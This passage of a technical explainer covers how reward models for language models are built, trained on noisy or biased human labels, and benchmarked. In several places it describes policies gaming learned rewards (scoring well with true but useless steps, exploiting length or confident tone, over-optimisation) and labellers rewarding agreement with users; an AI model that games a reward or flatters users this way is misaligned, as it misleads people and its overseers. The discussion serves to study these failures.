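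In a hypothetical example, a reward model scores two driving clips of three steps each. The first clip has two smooth steps that score 0.3 each and a sudden swerve that scores −1.2, for a total of −0.6. The second scores 0.1 at every step, for a total of 0.3. The second clip's total is 0.9 higher, so the predicted probability that a labeller prefers it is 71%.

A label that confirms this lowers the score of all three steps in the first clip equally, including the smooth ones. The label doesn't show which step was at fault, so the model can learn this only from many comparisons, in which smooth steps also appear in winning clips and swerves appear mostly in losing ones.

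The additive constant can also do harm. Adding $c$ to every step adds $cT$ to the total reward of a clip of $T$ steps. This cancels out when the two clips being compared have the same length, so the model fits the comparisons equally well for any $c$. But the policy's attempts may differ in length. If a robot can end an attempt by falling over, a large positive constant rewards it for staying upright as long as possible, and a large negative one rewards it for falling immediately.

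### Turning a language model into a scorer

Most reward models for text are language models with a different output. A language model reads text token by token and computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. Its final layer normally turns each hidden state into probabilities for the next token. The standard reward model, as Lambert describes it, replaces this layer with a linear head, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds the results to get a single score. The model reads the prompt and response together and applies the head at the last token, because only that token's hidden state reflects the whole response.

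Training adjusts the weights of the whole network, which all responses share, so it cannot move the score of A or C alone. With $\theta$ for the weights, the gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\bigl(1-s(\Delta)\bigr)\bigl(\nabla_\theta r(x,y_w) - \nabla_\theta r(x,y_l)\bigr).$$

Training on a label that ranks A above C also changes the scores of other answers about ibuprofen that produce similar hidden states. The reward model can therefore score responses that nobody has labelled. For the same reason, it can learn to reward length or a confident tone if these features often accompany the winning answer.

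*CAMEL* (2026) describes scalar models as efficient and stable but hard to interpret, because they output only a number. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) says that a network trained to predict text has to learn a different task for the new head, which can make it less reliable on text unlike its training data.

### Ratings, rankings and separate qualities

If labellers gave ratings, developers can fit the reward model by regression, which minimises the squared difference between the model's score and the rating. This fixes the score's zero point and unit, so a score near 4 means that labellers would probably rate the answer 4, and a developer could set a limit at that level. But the model also learns from differences in how strictly labellers use the scale.

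Ratings can also add information to a comparison. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin $m$ from the gap $\Delta$, making the loss $-\log s(\Delta - m)$. Suppose a labeller rated A at 5 and D at 2, which gives a margin of 3. The helpfulness scores also put A 3 points above D. The margin raises the loss from 0.05 to 0.69, so training keeps widening the gap. Lambert notes that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank as the team scaled up.

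For rankings, the Plackett-Luce model extends the same idea. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the answers, then the best of the rest, and so on. With the helpfulness scores, the order C, A, B, D has the probability

$$\frac{e^{2.5}}{e^{2.5}+e^{2}+e^{1}+e^{-1}} \cdot \frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{1}+e^{-1}} \cdot \frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+e^{-1}} \approx 0.54 \times 0.71 \times 0.88 \approx 0.33.$$

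This counts the ranking as one observation instead of six separate comparisons. Starling, a family of open chat models, used a loss of this kind.

Developers who have collected a label for each quality can give one network several heads. Each head applies its own weights to the same hidden state, so a helpfulness head could score C at 2.5 while a harm head flags it. The network processes the response only once, and each head can use features that the shared layers learned from the other heads' labels. However, a fault in the shared layers affects every head. If those layers never learned to represent doses, neither head's score can reflect them. Training separate networks takes more compute but makes such shared mistakes less likely, at least when the networks learn from different data. With either design, developers still have to decide how to combine the scores.

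### Scoring the steps of a solution

An outcome reward model learns from a label that marks a complete solution as right or wrong. In the common version, developers copy this label to every token, and the model learns to predict at each point whether the final answer will be correct. A process reward model learns from a label on each step. For $K$ steps with labels $v_i$ (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) and predicted probabilities $q_i$, the loss is

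$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \bigl[\, v_i \log q_i + (1-v_i)\log(1-q_i) \,\bigr].$$

The earlier answer about a child's dose gets the multiplication wrong. A process reward model might give its three steps (the weight, the dose per kilogram and the multiplication) probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10 of being correct. Their average is 0.65, which looks acceptable despite the mistake, while their minimum is only 0.10. Developers have to choose how to combine the step scores, and the minimum is clearly safer for a dose.

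Step scores also let a system abandon a bad line of reasoning before finishing it. But a correct step may not lead towards the solution, so a policy could collect high scores for true but useless statements. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* also points out that this kind of training treats each step as an independent classification problem, which can distribute the reward poorly.

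### The implicit reward in direct preference optimisation

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the policy itself serves as the reward model. The derivation that Lambert gives starts from the usual training objective, in which the policy $\pi$ earns the learned score but pays a penalty for moving away from its starting point, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

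1. The policy that maximises this is $\pi^*(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective equals $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$, so it is highest when the two are the same.
2. Write $\rho(y)$ for the probability that $\pi^*$ gives a response, divided by the probability that the starting policy gives it. Solving the first equation for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$.
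3. The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels out in the Bradley-Terry formula, as any added constant does.

Putting the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ leaves a loss that contains only probabilities that a language model can compute:

$$L = -\log s\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

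The implicit reward of a response is therefore $\beta$ times the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied its probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that triples the probability of A and halves that of B has a reward gap of 0.18. To reach the gap of 1.0 between A and B in the example, the policy would have to multiply the probability of A relative to B by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Shifts of this size are possible because every complete response starts with a tiny probability.

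DPO needs less computing power than reinforcement learning and is easier to set up. But its loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so the loss can fall even when both become less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. The probability then moves to responses outside the pair. DPO's implicit reward also seems to work less well than an explicit reward model for scoring responses in general. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models can identify which of four differently styled answers suits a prompt. Among 8-billion-parameter models from the open Tülu 3 family, the explicit reward model chose correctly in 62.7% of pairs and the DPO policy in 55.4%, where guessing would give 50%.

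### Writing a critique before judging

A generative reward model keeps the language model's normal output. It reads instructions for judging, the prompt and usually two responses, then writes a critique that ends with a verdict such as "A" or "B". In the simplest form of training, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the labeled verdict. The model can work through a calculation before deciding, and developers can change the criteria by rewriting the instructions. For answer C, a critique might state the daily limit and compare the recommended dose with it, and a reader could check both.

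According to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), writing these critiques, which run to hundreds of reasoning tokens, takes orders of magnitude more compute than producing a single scalar score. This is a serious drawback when training needs scores for large numbers of responses. The paper therefore combines both methods in one model and uses measures of confidence to decide when a quick score needs written reasoning. *CAMEL* also makes the written reflection depend on confidence.

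Reinforcement learning also requires a numerical reward, so a generative model's verdict has to be converted into a number. In the usual method, which Wang, Zhu and colleagues examined, the model compares each response with a reference response, and the reward is the probability it assigns to the response winning. They trained scalar and generative models on the same 40,500 human-labelled comparisons. The generative model was much better at ranking responses. But when they used 3-billion-parameter versions to train a policy, the generative version led by less than a point (31.4% against 30.5%) on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat answers judged by a language model.

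They attribute the lost advantage to the verdict probabilities. Once the model has written out its reasoning, the probability is often close to 0 or 1, so a narrow win and a clear win receive almost the same reward. They instead compared the sampled responses with one another and counted each one's wins, which raised the AlpacaEval 2 result to 36.4%. Comparing the responses with a fixed set of other answers gave 35.8%. The two kinds of model were not compared quite evenly, because the generative model was also trained on the labellers' written reasons, which the scalar model was not given.

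Rewards based on win counts preserve the order of the answers but contain little information about how much they differ in quality. If a judge consistently ranks the paracetamol answers A, B, D, C, they receive 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins. The gap between the refusal (D) and the overdose (C) is then the same as the gap between the two correct answers (A and B).

### Which kind judges better

The results depend on the task and the models tested. On RMGAP, the best scalar model, with 8 billion parameters, chose correctly in 70% of pairs. A generative judge with 7 billion parameters chose correctly in 44% to 67%, depending on which of four scoring methods turned its output into a choice. Zhou and Li also reworded each prompt twice without changing its meaning. Scalar models tended to be accurate and to keep their rankings stable across the three wordings, while among generative models, higher accuracy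 appeared to come with less stable rankings.

Generative models do better in comparisons that require reasoning. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists results on JudgeBench, which tests judgements about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Two scalar models score 62.5% and 65.0%, while most of the generative ones score between 75% and 82%. However, the scalar models date from 2024, so part of the gap may reflect newer base models and better data. The September 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook still says that generative models tend to lag behind existing reward models in evaluations. A scalar model is therefore a reasonable choice for judging style and tone, and is much cheaper to run. The expense of a generative model's written reasoning is easier to justify for a dose calculation.

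### Correct verdicts for the wrong reasons

A written critique is useful only if it identifies what makes one response better. Wang, Liu and colleagues measured how well models do this by splitting human labellers' explanations into separate points and counting how many each model also found. In one example, a user asked for advertisements within a limit of 100, which the labellers took to mean characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the response that the labellers preferred. The critique from o3, the larger model, mentioned that the other response broke the limit and left out the product's name, and it matched three of the four human points. The critique from o3-mini mentioned emojis and clear labels, and matched none. The best of the 19 models in the study found only about 40% of the human points.

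Training a model on the verdict alone lowered the share of the points humans had made that it also found from 25% to 21%, even as it got better at choosing the winner. The share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. When the model was also rewarded for matching the human reasons, it found 37% of the points.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, found the same drift in a judge with a more rigid procedure. Their model, RightDiff, judges each pair in four stages:

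1. It lists the differences between the two responses and marks each one as material or immaterial. Length and decorative formatting count as immaterial unless the prompt asks for them.
2. It turns the material differences into criteria.
3. It compares the responses on each criterion.
4. It weighs the results and names a winner.

The team first trained the model to imitate judgements written in this format by a much larger language model. It then used reinforcement learning on 5,000 pairs that the model judged inconsistently. The reward was $R = R_{\text{out}} \times R_{\text{align}}$. $R_{\text{out}}$ is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{align}}$ is the share of reference reasons that the model's differences and criteria match. Each of these statements can match only one reference reason, and statements beyond the number of reference reasons do not count. These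 rules prevent the model from earning a high reward with one vague remark or a very long list.

For comparison, the team trained another version on $R_{\text{out}}$ alone. Over 200 training steps, both versions earned similar rewards for correct verdicts, but the second version's reasons matched the reference reasons steadily less. The table shows the results on a separate set of human-labelled pairs.

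| Training of the 8-billion-parameter judge | Correct verdicts | Reference reasons found | Correct verdicts without matching reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 74.5% | 68.3% | 10.8% |
| Followed by training on verdicts alone | 75.1% | 54.1% | 22.5% |
| Followed by training on verdicts and reasons | 77.7% | 79.6% | 4.6% |

A team that tracked only verdict accuracy would conclude that training on verdicts had helped slightly. The drift also affected verdicts on harder material. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can disregard differences in style, training on verdicts alone reduced accuracy from 73.5% to 71.8%, while the full method raised it to 76.1%.

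Language models wrote the reference reasons, so "matching" means agreeing with another model's explanation. The full method also trained directly for this agreement, which makes it less surprising that it found 79.6% of the reference reasons. The decline when training on verdicts alone is more convincing, particularly because Wang, Liu and colleagues found it with human-written reasons. *R-Align* (2026) describes the same fault and gives the example of a judge that correctly prefers a response but credits its bullet points instead of its empathy.

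Chen and colleagues also claim that RightDiff has the best overall performance on two benchmarks, but the claim depends on which models they compared. Wang, Liu and colleagues list several generative models that score 83% to 87% on RM-Bench, well above RightDiff's 76.1%. When Chen's team used judges to choose training pairs for DPO, RightDiff produced a policy with a win rate of 56.4% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. A scalar model from the Skywork series, which takes much less compute to run, produced one with 55.1%, so better reasons brought only a small gain in this test.

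## Wrong, conflicting and biased labels

Suppose ten people compare two correct answers about paracetamol, A and B, and six choose A, the more detailed one. Some of the four who chose B may have clicked the wrong button, while others may want a short answer. Seven of the ten then prefer a third answer, C, to A. C reads well but gives the wrong daily limit, and most of the seven probably made the same mistake because they don't know the right one. Developers often use "noise" for random slips, real disagreement and shared bias, but collecting more labels affects each of them differently.

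Collecting more labels corrects only random mistakes. If labellers make such mistakes 20% of the time on a clear question, a majority of three is wrong 10% of the time and a majority of five 6%. Asking more people about A and B gives a better estimate of how many want a short answer, but it doesn't make them agree. If seven in ten labellers are persuaded by C's detail, asking a hundred people instead of ten makes it almost certain that the majority will favour the overdose.

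### What random slips do to the scores

Even slips leave a trace in the fitted scores. Write $p$ for the probability that a careful labeller prefers the better response, and $e$ for the share of labels that slips reverse. The better response then wins at the rate

$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e.$$

A true score gap of 2 gives $p = 0.88$. With $e = 0.2$, the observed rate is $0.6 \times 0.88 + 0.2 = 0.73$, and the Bradley-Terry model fits a gap of $\log(0.73/0.27)$, or about 0.99. More labels make this estimate more precise but do not move it towards 2.

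| True gap | Fitted gap, e = 0.1 | Fitted gap, e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 |
| Unlimited | 2.20 | 1.39 |

The ranking of responses stays the same as long as $e$ is below one half, so best-of-N still picks the same response. But the gaps between scores shrink, and the largest shrink most, which hides the difference between a poor answer and a disastrous one. Suppose a developer rejects any answer that scores more than 1.5 points below a reference answer. With a flip rate of 20%, a direct comparison with the reference could never produce a gap that large, so the rule would reject nothing. In training that penalises movement away from the starting policy, halving every gap has the same effect as doubling the penalty.

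Different causes can also produce the same observed rate. All labellers may share a mild preference for A, or they may share a strong one and make mistakes 20% of the time. The rate would also be 73% if 80% of labellers had a gap of 2 in favour of A and the other 20% had a gap of 2 in favour of B.

### How often labellers agree

The 73% agreement among Ouyang and colleagues' contractors in 2022 may overstate agreement among people in general. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that OpenAI had selected them partly for agreement with the researchers' rankings. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites a lower rate, 63%, for Anthropic's early labels. In *TaP* (2025), people comparing answers agreed nearly 80% of the time. If all disagreement came from independent slips, with each labeller flipping a label with probability $e$, two labellers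 would agree with probability $(1-e)^2+e^2$, and 73% agreement would imply a flip rate of about 16%.

Some recent datasets have much higher agreement, partly because their developers removed the disagreement. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five people label each of more than 40,000 pairs on a scale from −3 to 3. They kept only the three closest labels for each pair, and dropped the pair if even those were more than two points apart. Agreement among the remaining labels was 0.89, measured by a weighted Cohen's kappa, which counts large differences more heavily and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

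Similar filtering gave a kappa of 0.88 for HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the same series. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) restored the excluded labels and derived preferences from the helpfulness ratings, which gave a kappa of 0.39. Labellers preferred different responses in 24% of pairs, even after the researchers set aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences. In MultiPref, another dataset with several labels per pair, kappa was 0.27 and the share of such pairs was 39%.

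Agreement also depends on the topic. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) collected hate-speech labels for German TikTok comments and found that pairs of annotators agreed 56% to 69% of the time on contested topics, but over 90% on clear ones.

People also contradict themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared the ratings that the same person gave to similar items on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the ratings differed by that much in 36% of 673 pairs. One annotator gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help with sabotaging a reactor at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

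Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some labels record no preference, because people answer when asked even if they have no opinion. More careful instructions may not help when the prompt is a greeting, because there is little to prefer between the responses. The PluriHarms analysis uses only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the two prompts differ in meaning, so its 36% figure is not a general error rate.

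### Disagreement that isn't a mistake

Zhang and colleagues read samples of the response pairs that labellers disagreed on and recorded the likely causes, often several for one pair. Length was a likely cause in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. For example, labellers disagreed about whether a 356-word or a 53-word answer to a question about gold or silver necklaces was better. Formatting was a likely cause in 20% and 32% of the samples respectively, and unclear requests in 20% and 22%. Errors in the responses, which some labellers may have missed or excused, were a likely cause in only 14% and 24%.

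*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) tested whether careless reading could explain why annotators of the HateXplain dataset disagreed over which posts were hateful and which merely offensive. The annotators had highlighted the words that justified their labels. Most pairs of annotators who chose different labels had highlighted largely the same words, and some had highlighted exactly the same ones. They had evidently noticed the same evidence but applied different standards, so a reward model can't learn which standard is correct from more such labels.

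### What human labellers tend to favour

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people prefer answers that agree with the user. A language model judged whether each claim by the user was valid and placed each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It matched the human majority 92% of the time on a sample of 299 responses. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable response minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

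| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Labellers slightly prefer responses that agree with the user overall, and much of this preference is harmless, since a good answer should confirm a valid claim. Crowdworkers labelled HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early dataset, while Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of a public website and Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries. The bias is most worrying in Chatbot Arena, where voters favoured agreement most strongly when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. The responses also differed in other ways, so the figures don't show that agreement caused the choice, but they suggest that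 the bias depends on who the labellers are and what they are instructed to look for.

People also tend to prefer longer answers, although Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often disagree about the right length. Instructions may reduce such effects. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) told annotators to focus on substance, and only 5.9% of their written justifications mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned factors related to flattery or agreement. But labellers may not notice what influences them, so their stated reasons are weak evidence that the bias is absent. A preference for confident answers is harder to reduce through instructions, because a labeller who can't check the dose in C may rely on how sure it sounds.

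### What model judges tend to favour

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) separated bias from random errors. They sent each prompt to a judge twice to measure how often its verdict changed by chance. They then added a cue that should make no difference, such as a fake citation, and counted how many more verdicts changed.

Swapping the order of the answers changed an extra 37 and 21 verdicts per 100 for two LLM judges from 2024, but at most 6 for five judges from 2026. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the older judges, rewarded padding, while the 2026 judges marked it down. All five showed a length bias when the padding was in the better answer. The newer judges were no less sensitive to emotional tone and citations than the older ones.

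The study also covered eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict without writing an explanation. At the median, they cost 37 times less than the 2026 judges, but all eight had a position bias. When GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, so tone may not account for the whole drop. The judges' bias against citations may also be partly justified, since the citations were invented.

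Progress on position bias doesn't extend to every kind of judge. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that models judging text and images together were still sensitive to order, and even more sensitive to length.

A judge's preference for its own style is harder to measure because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, a judge may choose its own text for its quality. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes earlier work that used tasks with checkable answers to separate self-preference from quality. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour any text they find predictable, so the preference may extend beyond a judge's own writing.

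### Relabelling and filtering

Human review can correct slips. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), at least two people reviewed each annotation, and agreement on helpfulness, measured by kappa, rose from 0.47 to 0.71. But higher agreement doesn't prove the labels are more accurate, because reviewers can push labellers towards a shared convention. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators from one vendor tended to give strong verdicts, while those from another gave more hedged ones. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest the vendors' training may explain this, although the second group also had different and possibly easier prompts.

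Liu and colleagues found that filtering by language models alone barely helped. Adding more judges may not solve the problem if they share a bias. Language models in *TaP* agreed with one another over 90% of the time, more often than people did, and Lukassen and colleagues found that typed decision models and ordinary judges changed their verdicts on largely the same prompts. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) makes the general point that combining judges and reversing the order of answers reduces variation between judges but not the biases they share.

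Randomising the order of the answers helps with position bias by turning it into random labelling errors. Suppose labellers reverse 10% of labels when the better answer comes first and 30% when it comes second. With a random order, the overall flip rate is 20%, and *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) shows that developers can treat such uneven flips as if they occurred at a single average rate. Developers can't randomise length in the same way, because it is a property of the answer itself.

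*Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) found that filtering out annotators who behaved unusually often removed people with minority opinions instead of spammers, because most spammers' labels resembled those of good annotators. With most of the methods it tested, removing more annotators narrowed the range of opinions without catching spammers more accurately. Agreement scores can't reveal this loss, because removing a dissenter raises them.

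When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from the PluriHarms safety labels, the majority's harm classification changed for 18.6% of prompts. Annotators with above-median consistency rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the rest. Careless labellers may underestimate harm, but the scale also stops at 100, so someone who rates nearly everything close to the top will look consistent. Filtering on consistency could then remove people with a more permissive view. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering improves the resulting reward model.

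### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Developers can also keep all the labels and change the loss. Label smoothing treats each label as correct with probability $1-\alpha$:

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = -(1-\alpha)\log s(\Delta) - \alpha \log s(-\Delta).$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, a unanimous vote pushes the gap only to 2.2, which limits the damage from a confident mistake. But smoothing adds to the shrinkage, because on average it has the same effect as reversing another 10% of the labels. The fitted gap of 0.99 falls to 0.77.

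A noise-corrected loss works in the opposite direction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version for DPO, and the same correction applies to a reward model:

$$L_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{-(1-e)\log s(\Delta) + e \log s(-\Delta)}{1-2e}.$$

Averaged over many labels, this correction replaces the observed rate $q$ with $(q-e)/(1-2e)$. In the example, $(0.73-0.2)/0.6$ recovers 0.88 and the true gap of 2. The correction also magnifies chance variation, so estimating this preference rate as precisely as with clean labels takes about five times as many labels.

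The developer also has to know $e$. If the true rate is 20% and the developer assumes 25%, the fitted gap rises to 3.1. At an assumed 30%, the corrected preference rate exceeds 1, and training can widen the gap without limit. The guide suggests that rates of 5% to 20% cover most real data. But a single rate is a simplification, because people make more mistakes when comparing A with C than when comparing B with a refusal. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore estimates a separate flip probability for each pair from its content.

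Neither approach can distinguish a labelling mistake from a real disagreement. If 20% of labellers hold the opposite preference, a correction with $e = 0.2$ recovers the majority's gap of 2 and treats the minority's preference as an error. The minority's labels stay in the dataset, but their view has no effect on the score.

### Keeping disagreement in the model

A reward model can instead learn how much labellers differ. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict a mean and a variance for each response, using every label rather than the majority vote. They tested how well it distinguished pairs of responses that labellers disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random pair that labellers disagreed on as more divisive than a random pair they agreed on. Guessing scores 0.5. On MultiPref, the new model scored 0.62 and a Bradley-Terry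 model trained on the same labels scored 0.44. The new model also predicted individual preferences slightly better, at 66% against 65%. However, an AUROC of 0.62 is still too low to identify divisive pairs reliably.

Modelling particular people or groups requires several labels per prompt and a record of who gave each one. Many datasets publish only the combined label. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset that has 2,582 prompts with labels from at least ten people each. Such data can show whether a preference for short answers belongs to a stable group or varies from one label to the next. But correcting a mistake that every group shares, such as overlooking the dose in C, requires a check against an outside source.

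Once a model has identified a disagreement, developers still have to decide how the policy should respond. They might train it to ask what the user meant, or to refuse whenever some users would want a refusal. Model judges can penalise both choices. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and found 21 on which some models complied and others refused. For all 21, the benchmark's judge preferred the response that complied.

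## Testing a reward model before relying on it

Before developers use a reward model to choose answers or train a policy, they need to know how far to trust its scores. Testing it on labels they already have takes the fewest resources, and testing it by training a policy takes the most. Running the tests from least to most demanding lets developers fix a faulty reward model before they spend resources on the later tests.

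### Tests in order of cost

The easiest test is to measure how often the reward model gives the higher score to the response the labeller preferred, using held-out pairs, which are comparisons that developers kept out of training. Guessing scores 50%, and labelling errors usually keep even a perfect reward model below 100%. If errors reversed 20% of the labels, a perfect model would agree with only 80% of them. On 1,000 pairs, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so a one-point lead over another model is weak evidence that it is better. The average can also hide a serious fault. If five of the 1,000 pairs include a dangerous dose, a reward model that gets all five wrong loses only half a point, so developers should report accuracy on such pairs separately.

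Calibration can use the same pairs. A reward model is calibrated if labellers choose the higher-scoring response 80% of the time on pairs where it predicts 80%, and likewise at other levels. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts $n$ pairs into groups by predicted probability:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert a_b - c_b \rvert,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of pairs in group $b$, $c_b$ their average predicted probability and $a_b$ the share the model got right. Suppose the model predicts 90% on 600 pairs and gets 78% of them right, and predicts 60% on another 400 and gets 58% right. The error is $0.6 \times 12 + 0.4 \times 2 = 8$ percentage points.

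Overconfidence can often be corrected. *WildReward* (2026) used half of a set of test pairs to fit a formula that turns score gaps into probabilities, and found that these probabilities had an error below 3% on the other half. This shows that larger gaps went with more reliable choices, although the uncorrected probabilities may have been further off. A low error doesn't make a reward model informative, since a model that is 70% confident in its choice on every pair, and right on 70% of them, has an error of zero. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) uses a stricter target, the share of several annotators who prefer each response. This target still includes mistakes the annotators share, such as preferring the overdose in answer C.

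The next test needs new labels on pairs of responses from the current policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares five reward models trained on different mixtures of public UltraFeedback pairs and pairs from the policy to be trained. The model trained only on UltraFeedback was right on 76% of UltraFeedback pairs but only 59% of the policy's own. The model trained only on the policy's pairs was right on 63% of UltraFeedback pairs and 66% of the policy's own. A developer who checked only the UltraFeedback pairs would have chosen the first model over the second, even though the second was more accurate on this policy's responses.

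Controlled edits test whether the reward model responds to substance or style. Developers take answer A and change one thing at a time. Raising the dose above the daily limit should lower the score sharply, while turning the sentences into bullet points should barely move it. Someone has to check that each edit changed nothing else.

RM-Bench, a public benchmark with 1,327 prompts, applies this idea. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that the wrong answers to the benchmark's chat questions are correct GPT-4o answers with factual errors inserted. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that RM-Bench also varies how polished the responses look. Liu and colleagues report that a 2024 reward model scored 93.1% on RewardBench, an ordinary accuracy test, but only 64.7% on RM-Bench.

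Best-of-N selection tests the reward model on responses chosen for their high scores, where its mistakes matter most. Developers might sample 16 responses to each prompt and ask new labellers to compare the top-scoring one with a random one of the 16. Repeating this with larger N shows whether the selected responses keep improving. The reward model's scores can't show this, because the highest score rises with N on average even if the selected responses get no better.

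The last test is a short training run, with fresh judgements of the policy's responses at regular intervals. It tests the reward model together with the prompts, the starting policy and the training algorithm. A short run may end before over-optimisation begins, so researchers also fit scaling laws to predict over-optimisation.

### The public benchmarks

Public benchmarks let developers compare reward models on the same items. *RewardBench* (2024) was the first in wide use. Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, and the items cover chat, safety and reasoning. The benchmark no longer separates the leading models well, since several open models that Liu and colleagues compared score between 93% and 95%. Overlap between training data and the benchmark may explain some of these scores. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that the developers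 of one leading model had to remove 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* notes that the benchmark also favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder. Most of its 1,865 items have one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25% on those. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users. One item asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The right response concludes that it is acute and scalene, while the three wrong ones call it obtuse.

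Another item asks for a colour of the rainbow and has seven right answers. The reward model should score all seven above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be wider than the spread among the right ones. Some items depend on a policy judgement. For example, when a user asks for a detailed guide to building a tattoo gun at home, only a refusal counts as right, although some developers would want their chatbot to help.

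Later benchmarks test narrower uses. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) lists some for instruction following, web agents and answers based on retrieved documents, and *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) covers responses that mix text and images. The table gives the highest scores from a comparison in *Skill-RM* (June 2026). It includes JudgeBench, the test of knowledge and reasoning mentioned earlier.

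| Benchmark | Highest score | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 85.0 | Skill-RM, using a 27-billion-parameter language model |
| RM-Bench | 92.8 | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters |
| JudgeBench | 85.2 | Skill-RM, using a 122-billion-parameter language model |

No model led on all three benchmarks, and a model's average on one benchmark can differ widely from its scores on particular categories. The same Skywork model averaged 84.1 on RewardBench 2 in 2025. It got 96.7% of the safety items right but only 66.3% of the items that tested precise instructions, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a lower average, 79.5, but scored 89.8% on mathematics, compared with 77.6% for the Skywork model.

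### Why a small average error can lead to a large loss

A reward model that is accurate on labelled data may become inaccurate once a policy is optimised against it. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, by Fluri and colleagues, argues that low error on the training distribution does not guarantee low regret, which is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best available policy. Training the policy changes which responses are common, so a mistake that almost never appeared in the test can come to affect most of the policy's responses.

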